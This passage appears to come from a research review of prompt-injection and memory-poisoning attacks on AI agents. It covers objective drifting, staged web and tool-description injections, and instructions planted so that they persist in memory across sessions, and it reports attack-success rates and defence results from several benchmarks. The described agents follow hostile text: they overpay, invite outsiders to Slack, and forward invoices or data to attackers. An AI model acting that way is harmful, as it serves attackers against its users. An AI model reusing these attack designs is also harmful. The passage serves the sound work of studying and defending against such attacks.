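One of the published runs shows objective drifting at work. The user wanted a quick-drying shirt in a particular size for under $70, and the agent had instructions to keep the cost down. On clean pages it saw prices from $13.71 to $59.99 and bought the cheapest shirt. With three hostile texts in the search results and four on a product page, it paid $49.99. Jiang and colleagues scored its frugality at 1.0 in the clean run and 0.22 in the attacked one, which fits the formula

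F = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min),

where *p* is the price paid and the other terms are the highest and lowest prices seen. The shirt was still within the user's limit, so she might not have noticed anything wrong.

This looks like a changed objective, but a false belief could have had the same effect. Some of the hostile texts are written as clarifications from the user, and others cite a company's purchasing policy. The attack is less gradual than its name suggests, since some of the texts directly contradict the instruction to be frugal. The example ends with one purchase, so it does not show whether the agent would have gone on to choose expensive socks.

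### Repeating the user's request

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against these attacks. One repeats the user's request at every round, and the other is a detector, a small language model trained to find malicious instructions in the data that tools return. The table gives attack success rates with each defence.

| Agent | Drifting, request repeated | Drifting, detector | Task injection, request repeated | Task injection, detector |
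|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 69.0% | 25.3% | 95.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 37.9% | 19.8% | 68.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3% | 15.8% | 31.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-5.1, repeating the request cut objective drifting from 73.7% to 31.0% but barely changed task injection, which went from 21.5% to 20.8%. This difference makes sense if objective drifting replaces a goal and task injection adds a task. The shopping agent cannot buy both the cheapest shirt and the best one, so a reminder to buy cheaply conflicts directly with the attacker's objective. But a reminder to buy a shirt gives the agent no reason to stop forwarding the order history, especially if it believes doing so will get the user a discount.

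The same tendency is weaker on the other models. Repeating the request reduced task injection by about a fifth on Llama-3.1 and a quarter on Gemini 3 Flash, but it reduced objective drifting by a larger proportion than task injection on each of the five models vulnerable to both attacks. The drifting samples seem to be small, however. On GPT-5.1, the undefended rate is consistent with 14 successes in 19 cases and the rate with the request repeated is consistent with 9 in 29, so the two rates may not come from the same set of cases. The task injection rates are all consistent with 144 cases, with 31 successes on GPT-5.1 before the defence and 30 after it.

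Repeating the user's request would also correct an agent's false belief about what they want, so the effect of repeating it on objective drifting does not show that the agent's goal had been replaced.

The detector was usually the more effective defence, and reduced task injection on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences against one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. The detector's results for objective drifting and task injection support that conclusion only weakly, although an attacker who tuned the texts to evade the detector might do better.

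### Steering from outside

AgentLAB's attacker adapts to what the agent does, so its successes may show how well the attacker can steer rather than how well the agent can pursue the attacker's objective. Let *h₀* be the probability that a diverted agent stays diverted for one more step with no new hostile text. Let *r* be the probability that fresh text recaptures an agent that would otherwise have returned to the user's task. The probability of staying diverted is then

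h = h₀ + (1 − h₀)r.

If *h₀* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, *h* is 0.98. An attacker who keeps writing holds the agent for ten steps about 82% of the time, while one who stops holds it only 11% of the time. Another agent might have an *h₀* of 0.98 and need no further steering. Success rates measured while the attacker is still active do not distinguish between these two agents.

The objection applies most directly to objective drifting. In task injection, the attacker revises its texts only between runs, but they still guide the agent from one place to the next. In a published example, the user only wants the agent to read a web page. Text on the page sends the agent to a colleague's inbox and to another page for information it supposedly needs. The inbox contains a false policy, and the other page reports a false error and prescribes three actions in the chat service Slack to fix it. The agent then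 invites an outsider to the workspace, adds him to a channel and removes him again. Because the last page names the tools and values to use, the agent has very little to plan for itself.

An experiment could separate steering from self-sustained pursuit by cutting off the hostile text partway through a run. The agent might have to buy twenty items as cheaply as possible. After the first purchase that follows the attacker's preference, the tester would assign the run at random to one of four conditions:

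1. The attacker keeps writing new text in response to the agent.
2. The agent keeps meeting hostile text, but the attacker wrote it for a different run.
3. All later pages are clean, and the earlier hostile text stays in the working context.
4. All later pages are clean, and the tester also deletes the earlier hostile text, leaving only what the agent wrote and did.

If the agent goes back to buying cheaply as soon as the pages are clean, the attacker was steering it. If it keeps buying expensive items in condition 3, the text it has already read is enough to sustain the objective. If it does so in condition 4, its own words and purchases are enough, as they seem to be for some models given a history in which the goal has already drifted. Comparing conditions 1 and 2 would show how much the attacker's adaptation contributes. The experiment would also need runs with no attack, because an agent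 may sometimes buy an expensive item anyway.

AgentLAB's published results do not include such a cut-off. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) removes the adaptation by fixing its staged injections in advance, using a complete run without an attack. But it keeps only injections that reach their target while the user's task continues. The resulting set is useful for testing monitors, but it cannot be used to measure how often agents would stay diverted.

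### A detour without new hostile text

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the cut-off experiment. The attacker plants at most three texts in the part of a website or file system that outsiders can edit. The first is a lure that diverts the agent without mentioning the attacker's goal. The second, further along, presents that goal as a prerequisite for the user's task. The last, at the entrance to a restricted area, instructs the agent to enter, complete the goal, leave and resume its work. The attacker cannot see or edit the restricted area, so the agent meets no new hostile text there and has to adapt the attacker's rough guess at the necessary steps to the pages it finds.

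The tests used longer versions of WASP's GitLab and Reddit tasks, along with file-browsing tasks from another benchmark. Liu and colleagues simplified the attacker's operations so that an agent would not appear safe just because it was incompetent. The main target was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, whose 126 runs on the long web tasks ended as follows.

| | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
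|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal achieved | 60 | 12 |
| Attacker's goal not achieved | 42 | 12 |

The agent completed the user's task in 83% of the runs where the attack succeeded and 78% of those where it failed. So on these tasks, serving the attacker did not make the agent less likely to complete the user's task, which is typical when an attack adds a task to the user's. The agent began to pursue the attacker's goal in 113 runs and achieved it in 72 of them (about 64%).

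Runs in which the agent was diverted lasted 16.6 steps on average, compared with 9.9 for the rest, so the diversion seems to have added only about seven steps. This estimate is rough because the agent stayed on its original task in only 13 runs.

In single runs on the long GitLab tasks, the agent completed the user's task 96% of the time without an attack and 75% of the time with one. The drop was larger on medium-length GitLab tasks, from 92% to 42%, and on file tasks, from 95% to 40%. The attacker's goal in the file tasks was to make the agent find a sensitive file and email its contents out, which it did in only a quarter of single runs.

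Removing the planted texts one at a time gives some indication of how much steering the agent needed. With all three in place, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of single runs on the long GitLab tasks. The rate was 33% without the lure, 38% without the prerequisite text, and 12.5% without the text at the entrance. Without the entrance text, the agent could still have read that the attacker's goal was a requirement, but it rarely achieved that goal. This suggests that the agent depended on outside steering, although the entrance text also contained directions, so removing it took away information as well as pressure.

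The agent's behavior inside the restricted area is evidence for the other side. It carried out the attacker's operation, and often returned to the user's task, without reading anything new from the attacker. But the earlier instructions were still in its history, so this resembles condition 3 of the cut-off experiment for only a few steps.

One of the defences tested on WebTrap suggests that reminders can help against added tasks. At each step, it restated the user's task and told the agent to ignore any injected instructions. On the long GitLab tasks, the agent still started the attacker's task in every run, but the reminder seems to have interrupted it, as the attack's success rate fell from 67% to 12.5%. Completion of the user's task also fell, from 75% to 50%. This reminder was stronger than AgentLAB's because it explicitly warned against other instructions.

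### Planted guidance and live correction

In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 120 malicious tasks that need 5.5 tool calls on average. The attacker is the user, so no innocent user has a task that could survive the attack. The attacker tries to get around the agent's hidden system instructions and controls the descriptions of some tools and the text they return. Without an external safety filter, the attack succeeded in 77.5% of tasks on Claude Sonnet 5 and 96.7% on a DeepSeek model, with five other models in between. With the filter, the rates ranged from 36.9% to 69.2%.

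The study measures the effect of live corrections separately, though in a different setting. The attack combines a disguised request with guidance planted in the tool descriptions before the run. It also adds corrections to the tools' results whenever the agent leaves the planned path. Against DeepSeek with the filter on, the request alone succeeded in 27.5% of tasks. Adding only the live corrections raised this to 37.5%, and adding only the planted guidance raised it to 66.7%. With both, the rate was 69.2%, so once the guidance was in place, live corrections made the attack succeed in only three more tasks out of 120.

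An attacker can therefore direct an agent through five or six calls without responding to it. The agent was still not sustaining the objective by itself, because the tool descriptions stayed in its context throughout the run and indicated what should follow each step.

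## How injected instructions enter memory and return

An attack can outlast a session only if the agent stores something that brings the attacker's objective back later.

### Four stages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this attack cross-session stored prompt injection and divide it into four stages. For the invoice assistant, they would be:

1. Injection: the supplier's email, with its paragraph about copies, enters the working context.
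2. Persistence: the assistant saves a note that copies of outgoing invoices go to the outside address, and the session ends.
3. Incorporation: a month later, the note enters the context of a new session.
4. Activation: the assistant follows the note and copies the stranger.

Let *P* be everything that outlasts a session, such as notes, files and database entries. At each step, the program around the model may take some part of it, *p* = Access(*P*), and combine it with the developer's instructions *I*, the history of the current session *H* and the current request *q*. The result is the context *C* that the model sees:

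C = A(I, H, p, q),

where *A* is the program's method of assembling a context. A note that is in *P* but never enters *p* has no effect. The attacker cannot edit either of them and can only supply text in the hope that the agent's normal work will turn it into part of *P*. The note need not repeat the attacker's words, as long as their influence survives.

Xie and colleagues compare this with stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. Suppose a shop's site lets customers post reviews, and an attacker posts one that contains a small program. If the site saves the review and displays it without precautions, every later visitor's browser runs the program as if the shop had written it. The attacker visits only once, and the harm can occur long afterward. In an agent, the stored state corresponds to the review database and the model to the browser.

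The attack works less reliably on an agent than on a browser. A website normally keeps the review exactly as posted, and a browser runs whatever program the page contains, but an agent may reword the text before saving it, fail to look it up later, or read it and ignore it. The usual defense on a website is to mark the review as text to display so that browsers don't run it, but no marking reliably stops a language model from following an instruction it reads.

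### Where instructions wait and how they return

An injected instruction can persist in the agent's memory, its workspace files or the records of applications it uses. The invoice assistant might save the copying rule as a remembered preference, write it into a billing checklist in the accounts folder, or enter the outside address in the client database as a billing contact. The database entry no longer looks like an instruction, and the assistant would send copies to that address because billing contacts receive invoices.

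Stored text can return when the program loads it at the start of every session, when a search finds it, or when the agent comes across it while working, for example by opening the checklist or querying the database.

A search by similarity usually relies on an embedding, which converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If E(q) is the embedding of the request and E(k) that of a stored entry, their similarity is

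sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖),

and the program retrieves the few entries with the highest scores. A note about copies of invoices would probably score well when the owner asks for the month's billing, but poorly when she asks for a dentist's appointment.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, text stored in places that are always loaded entered every later context, while text that had to be found by a search did so only about half the time. Most failures at this stage (79.4%) occurred because no search took place.

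In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between two open-source personal agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Once an attacker's instruction was in memory, it influenced a later, related request in 64.7% of cases on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw.

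Always-loaded files therefore matter most to an attacker who wants lasting control. Someone who wants copies of all the firm's correspondence needs the model to see the malicious rule in every session, whatever the owner asks for. A note that loads only when a search finds it is less reliable. An assistant that gets the same billing request each month will probably find the note nearly always or hardly ever, but even a note it always finds gives the attacker influence over only that kind of request. If searches were less regular, and the note had an independent, even chance of coming back in each monthly session, it would be present in all twelve sessions of a year only once in 4,096 cases.

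HERMES also gives a saved instruction higher priority. The supplier's paragraph first arrives as a tool result, at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy. If the assistant saves it, the paragraph returns in the system prompt, at the top. The owner might notice a strange line more easily in a short file than in a database of thousands of entries, but only if she reads the file.

### Measuring each stage

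Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 cases in e-commerce, travel and finance, to measure the stages separately. The agent system resembled OpenClaw and had 14 tools in each domain, including email, files and memory. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could update a particular store. The researchers then ended the session, keeping the stored state but discarding the conversation, and gave the agent an innocent request in a new session. They ran every case three times.

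Let *N* be the number of valid attempts, *N_W* the number in which the agent stored the attacker's content, *N_I* the number in which that content entered the later context, and *N_A* the number in which it achieved the attacker's objective. The end-to-end success rate is then

N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I).

The table shows each model's rates, averaged over the three domains. Except in the last column, each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous stage.

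| Model | Written | Incorporated | Activated | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 47.9% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 88.7% | 78.7% | 47.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 82.7% | 77.6% | 62.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.2% | 71.6% | 25.2% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.9% | 98.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Published overall average | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

In e-commerce, for example, GLM-5.1 stored the injected content in 37.0% of attempts. The content came back in 93.3% of those cases and always took effect when it did, which gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.00 = 0.345. The published figure is 34.6%, and averaging over repeated runs can explain the difference. Multiplying the overall averages gives about 43% instead of 41.9%, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of the products.

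GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 had nearly the same end-to-end rate, although GLM-5.1 stored the attacker's content in fewer than half of the attempts. It usually acted on that content when it came back, while MiniMax-M2.7 stored much more but acted on a smaller share of it. Across all the models, 71.3% of the failures to store were explicit refusals. If GLM-5.1 refused the least plausible requests, the ones it stored were those it was more likely to follow, which would partly explain its high activation rate. Llama-3.1-8B stored almost everything but acted on only a quarter of what came back, so an agent that saves text readily is not necessarily easy to control later.

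These figures may not apply to the supplier's email, because the agent in XSPI-Bench received the attacker's request at the start of the first session, much as it would from a user. Xie and colleagues also define an indirect version, in which the text comes from an outside source such as a web page or file, but they don't report separate rates for it in their main results. Models learn to give users more weight than tool results, so the 77.4% write rate could be too high for indirect injection.

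### False facts, actions and preferences

XSPI-Bench included attacks with three kinds of objective. Factual attacks, meant to plant a false premise, succeeded end to end in 73.6% of cases. The end-to-end rate was 35.5% for action attacks, meant to change what the agent did with its tools, and 6.8% for preference attacks, meant to bias its choice between permitted options.

Preference attacks never succeeded on GPT-5-mini. Their success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 41.2% in finance but varied widely between repetitions. No other model exceeded 14.8% in any domain. Many single-model figures are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each is based on about nine cases, so the overall averages are more reliable.

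This result counts against the claim that memory preserves an attacker's goal. If the three kinds of attack were about equally common, nearly two-thirds of the successes planted a false fact, and an agent with a false belief is still working for its owner. A successful action attack may show only that the agent adopted a standing rule. Preferences are closest to a goal because they determine which outcome the agent considers better, but they hardly ever carried over. Xie and colleagues explain that a stored preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses. In 52.7% of the failures at the activation stage, the agent kept its existing criteria.

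Goals may still be able to survive in memory despite the low rate. AgentLAB's objective-drifting attacks often changed an agent's priorities within a single session, though they relied on repeated hostile text. XSPI-Bench does not test whether a preference established that thoroughly would survive in the agent's notes.

A stored false fact can keep serving the attacker, because the agent may act on it in every session until the owner corrects it.

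### How much access the attacker needs

Early attacks on memory required the attacker to have write access to it. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) placed malicious examples directly in the memory or reference library of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. The agent retrieved these examples when the user's request contained a trigger phrase, which the attacker also had to get into the request. In 81.2% of tests, every example the agent retrieved was malicious, and the agent then took the attacker's action 59.4% of the time.

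The reported end-to-end rate of 62.6% is harder to interpret. In one version of the healthcare agent, the harmful outcome occurred in 68.9% of tests, although the agent took the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the tests where it retrieved the malicious examples. The same agent handled only about a third of ordinary requests correctly, so some of the outcomes counted as successful attacks may have been ordinary failures.

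*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary requests, without direct access to the agent's memory. It targets an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves requests together with its own reasoning and later uses similar records as worked examples. The attacker adds a misleading remark to a request, which leads the agent to reason, for instance, that one patient's data is now under another patient's name. The attacker then removes the remark over a series of requests, while the agent imitates its earlier records and keeps reaching the same conclusion. The final record contains a normal-looking question and the agent's own faulty reasoning.

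In MINJA's tests, the agents produced the attacker's intended reasoning in 98.2% of injection attempts and repeated it for 76.8% of later requests about the target. On one set of medical records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of legitimate requests in memory rose from 25 to 100, but it changed much less on another set and in a shopping test.

Other attacks require only a document that the agent reads, not an account on the victim's system. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a README, the file that explains a software project. When a data-analysis agent ran the code in the README, it created a memory of 110 supposed past successes, ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping checks on the data. The agent searched its memory both by meaning and by shared words, so a bad record could be retrieved by matching a request in either way.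 Over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were bad (47.9%), compared with about four expected from random selection.

Srivastava and He describe the result as persistent "behavioral drift", but they measured only which records the agent retrieved, not whether it followed them. The attack also required the agent to run the code in the document, not just read it, which let the attacker write the whole memory store, including the 100 harmless records.

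In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who only publishes text and has no contact with the victim. They note that the agent's memory software rewrites what it saves, which can undo the attacker's preparation. In tests of four earlier attacks, adapting the text to match likely requests reduced how often the agent stored it from 59.4% to 47.3%. Rewriting during storage then reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

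Their own attack, PipePoison, tests the injected text on the attacker's copies of agent systems and revises it for whichever stage is failing. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory software, agents stored the attacker's content in 76.1% of cases and retrieved a memory derived from the text in 94.2%. They achieved the attacker's objective in 73.4% of all cases, compared with 0.35% without the attack. The victim's memory held 1,000 other entries, including the correct answers.

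Few cases in PipePoison therefore failed after the content reached memory, whereas many in XSPI-Bench failed at activation. One reason may be that PipePoison's attacker tuned the text for use as well as for storage. The choice of objectives may also matter. Zang and colleagues adapted their tasks from tests of long-term memory and do not report facts and preferences separately, so many of their successes may have involved false facts, which were the easiest to plant in XSPI-Bench.

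*MemoryDojo* (2026) also restricts the attacker to altering a tool result, and follows the effects through later sessions.

### Four ways of writing to memory

Dash and colleagues examine what leads an agent to save an outsider's text. They distinguish four channels by what starts the write and what determines its content:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something and stores what the instruction specifies.
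- The system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction or the end of a session triggers a summary, and the program saves the summary to memory.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They also list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Some are in the model, which may mistake data for instructions or lose track of a passage's source. Others come from vague rules about what to save and from summarisation prompts that don't separate trusted from untrusted text. The software often has no check between the decision to save something and the write to memory.

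Learned procedures carry an additional risk because HERMES can revise a skill after using it and treats any step that ran without an error as validated. If copying the stranger became part of a billing skill, each month that step ran without an error would count as evidence for keeping it.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure these risks, with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. The table shows how often the agent stored the attacker's instruction and how often a stored instruction influenced how the agent handled a related request in a new session.

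| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary will keep it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
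| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software and instructions around it. HERMES saves to memory more freely and also loads its memory automatically. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make its memory easier to poison.

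Stored commands influenced later behaviour on HERMES more often than false facts did, which seems to conflict with the results of XSPI-Bench. But many of these commands leave a standing rule, such as skipping a security check for a certain user. The agent can follow such a rule without changing what it regards as a good outcome, whereas XSPI-Bench's preference attacks had to change what it regards as good. Together, the two studies suggest that memory carries facts and rules forward much better than it carries objectives.

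MPBench tested only one model, and its follow-up requests were on the same subject as the stored text, which made the text more likely to return. For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench gave the agent the hostile text directly, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The rates could differ in normal use.

### What injection detectors miss

Many defences against prompt injection look for commands in incoming text, but a memory attack may not contain one. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on MPBench. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its detector, did best, catching 67.7% of attacks with false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. CommandSans caught 52.3% of attacks but raised false alarms on 45% of harmless cases. PIGuard caught 38.3% with almost no false alarms, and DataFilter caught 23% with false alarms on 53.3%.

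All four detectors did worse when the text contained no explicit command. PromptArmor detected 84.4% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks nearly closed its gap between the two kinds, with detection rates of 48.3% and 46.7% respectively. But it still missed more than half of the attacks, and it caught slightly fewer of the obvious ones than before.

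Xie and colleagues tested four detectors on the attacker's text when it first arrived and on the stored version when it returned. PIGuard, again the best, caught 14.8% at the first point and 36.2% at the second. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that research on defending memory has mostly addressed attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA, which do not arrive through what the agent ordinarily reads.

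Defences inside the memory system helped more in some cases. Zang and colleagues tested eight defences against PipePoison, and these reduced its success rate from 67–73% to 41–66%. Labelling memories that came from tools as untrusted lowered the rate to 51–56%, although the agent retrieved those memories about as often as before. The most effective defence, which found and merged contradictory memories, lowered it to 41–48%. In these tests, the memory already held correct answers for the false entries to contradict. A new rule about copying invoices might not contradict anything in the assistant's memory, so this defence could miss it.

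## What stored instructions do in later sessions

An instruction in an agent's memory can do harm for as long as the agent keeps reading and following it. How much harm it does depends on how often the agent reads it, how many kinds of work it affects, and whether the owner can see that something is wrong.

### One poisoned result and the sessions after it

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tracks a single injection through a long series of tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. The agent then handles ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, one per session. Each session starts with a fresh context that contains the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieves for it.

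The benchmark has 155 of these series. Of these, 93 each use tasks from a single domain and run for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains over 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks, but with a memory that already holds about 50 ordinary conversations.

The researchers tested five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps a note on each session and links related notes. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Memora stores facts with links to the sessions they came from. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that is loaded into the model's context in every session.

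In each domain the attacker wants one fixed action, such as a particular email, a $10 transfer to a certain account or a recommendation of a certain hotel. The insertion rate is the share of runs in which memory holds the injected text, a rewording of it or a recognisable part of it after the first session. Let *r* be the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns some of that content, and *u* the share of those tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. If the agent never takes that action without the content, the share of all later tasks affected is

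b = r · u.

With A-MEM and an ordinary injected text, *r* was 0.898 and *u* was 0.234. Their product, 0.210, matches the measured figure. The product also matches the measurement in the other four systems, so the agent almost never took the attacker's action in a later session unless some of the injected text had reappeared.

The agent in these runs was GPT-5.6-Luna. The insertion rate for ordinary texts was about 98% or higher in four systems and 61% in Mem0, which may lose an instruction when it reduces a session to facts. Retrieval varied much more. Graphiti keeps the whole session but returns only short facts about relations. In one banking run, it stored the injected text word for word but returned facts that omitted it.

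### Obedience at first sight and on return

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revise the injected text for each memory system, using test runs in a separate environment. The purpose was to affect a larger share of later tasks rather than to strengthen the immediate effect. The table compares the ordinary texts with these optimised ones in the single-domain series.

| Memory system and text | Obeyed at once | Returned in later tasks (*r*) | Obeyed when returned (*u*) | Later tasks affected (*b*) |
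|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, ordinary | 25.3% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| A-MEM, optimised | 19.4% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti, ordinary | 23.1% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Graphiti, optimised | 4.3% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta, ordinary | 24.2% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Letta, optimised | 25.8% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0, ordinary | 21.0% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Mem0, optimised | 9.7% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
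| Memora, ordinary | 23.1% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Memora, optimised | 24.7% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

With ordinary texts, the immediate effect was larger than the later one in all five systems. But in every system except Mem0, the agent was about as likely to obey the text when it came back as when it first appeared. The later effect was smaller mainly because the text did not always come back.

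A smaller effect per task can still add up to more harm. The single-domain series have 7.6 later tasks on average, so with A-MEM, a hundred ordinary attacks would produce about 25 harmful sessions immediately and about 160 later. The later total is also larger in the other four systems.

In all five systems, optimised texts took effect more often in later tasks than at once, the reverse of the result for ordinary texts. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed at once in 19.4% of runs but took the attacker's action in 44.0% of later tasks. The change came mostly from greater obedience, since retrieval rose by much less, and in Graphiti it fell slightly. In Graphiti and Mem0, the optimised text was much less likely than the ordinary one to take effect at once. Someone who checked the agent right after it read the text would usually have found nothing wrong.

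The later effect was larger than the immediate one in all five systems only for GPT-5.6-Luna, the model the texts were optimised against. With the same texts, the later effect was larger in three systems for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in two for GLM-5.3-Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, which ran without reasoning, the immediate effect was larger in all five. That model followed the text immediately in 48–72% of runs, but with Graphiti it took the attacker's action in only 0.3% of later tasks, even though the text was retrieved in 38% of them. Instructions that work well from memory may therefore need to be tailored somewhat to the model that will read them.

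The harm was concentrated in fewer runs with Letta than with A-MEM. With Letta and the ordinary text, the attack affected at least one task in only 16.7% of runs, but those runs had about seven affected tasks each. With A-MEM, it reached 45.7% of runs, with about three and a half affected tasks each. Letta's core memory, which is recalled without a search, probably explains the difference.

### Copies the agent makes

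The injected text can return because the original entry is still in memory, which the researchers call persistence, or because later sessions have written new entries that contain it, which they call propagation. Suppose the invoice assistant finds the note about the outside address, copies that address on twelve invoices, and saves a record of the month's work that mentions the copies. The next month's session may retrieve the note, the record or both.

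MemoryDojo's program leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so old text isn't stored again just because it was retrieved. A new copy can come only from what the agent wrote, did or read during the session, or from the memory system revising its own entries.

With A-MEM and the ordinary text, 60% of the sessions that received injected content got it only from original entries, 8% only from newer entries and 32% from both. With the optimised text, these shares were 37%, 13% and 50%. The share that got injected content from newer entries, alone or with original ones, therefore rose from 40% to 63%. It also rose in Letta (23% to 54%), Mem0 (22% to 46%), Graphiti (18% to 37%) and Memora (38% to 52%).

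The researchers suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like established practice. This fits the evidence on goal drift that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past actions. But the causation could also run the other way, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of it. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to delete the newer entries in some runs and compare how often the agent obeys with and without them.

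Propagation makes the attack harder to undo. An owner who deletes the supplier's note may still have months of billing records that describe the copies. With A-MEM and the optimised text, deleting only the original entries would have left some injected content in 63% of the sessions that received any. Some of that content would be fragments, which count as retrieved but may be too incomplete for the agent to follow.

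Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, studied injected text that makes an agent keep reloading it. One of their agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash, kept only the most recent part of its history in memory, so newer material eventually pushed out everything older, including four standard injections. The reloading attack made the agent return to the attacker's web page in every round, and each visit put a fresh copy of the text in memory. The text stayed in memory throughout about 20 later rounds of unrelated tasks.

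This kind of persistence depends on the attacker's page. The agent can't renew the text if the page goes offline, and it receives new instructions if the attacker edits the page. The attacker is therefore still steering the agent, which falls short of self-sustained pursuit. The copies in MemoryDojo are better evidence of self-sustaining influence, because the attacker supplies nothing after the first tool result.

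The other memory that Yang and colleagues tested was a searchable database of 3,000 entries. The agent stored about 240 copies of the attacker's text, compared with about 100 for the standard injections. A search that returned 50 entries included about 23 malicious ones. However, the agent had first worked through 300 tasks designed to bring it to the attacker's material. That is less than one copy per task, so the exposures alone could explain the total without any copying by the agent.

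The attack also succeeded much less often when the memory system rewrote what it saved. Its success rate in later rounds was about 77% when the system kept the raw history, about 12% when it stored the agent's reflections on its work, and about 3–15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that the remaining successes matter because rewriting can turn an injected command into a permanent rule. MemoryDojo gives some support to this warning, since optimised texts survived in systems that extract, link and revise what they store.

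### Other work, later sessions and fuller memories

MemoryDojo's mixed series show how much the effect depends on the kind of task. In this table, the first three results columns are for series that began with an empty memory, and the last is for series that began with about 50 ordinary conversations stored. Each figure is the share of later tasks in which the agent took the attacker's action.

| Memory system | Tasks in the attack's domain | Tasks in other domains | All tasks | All tasks, memory already in use |
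|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Outside the attack's domain, the agent often received the instruction but did not act on it. A-MEM returned injected content in 82% of tasks within the domain and 66% of tasks outside it, but the share of those cases in which the agent obeyed fell from 27% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the instruction seems less relevant to a different kind of task. Missing tools may also contribute, because each domain has its own tools and an agent posting on Slack may have no way to transfer money.

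The effect also weakened with time in A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, where the agent took the attacker's action less often after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at around 15%, and injected content came back in more than half of tasks even late in the series.

Copying may have failed to prevent the decline because too few new notes carried the instruction. A-MEM writes one note per session. If every session in which the agent obeyed the instruction produced a note containing it, 44% of new notes in the optimised single-domain series would carry the instruction, but only about 8% in the mixed series. At the lower rate, ordinary notes would soon outnumber the copies and compete with them in every search.

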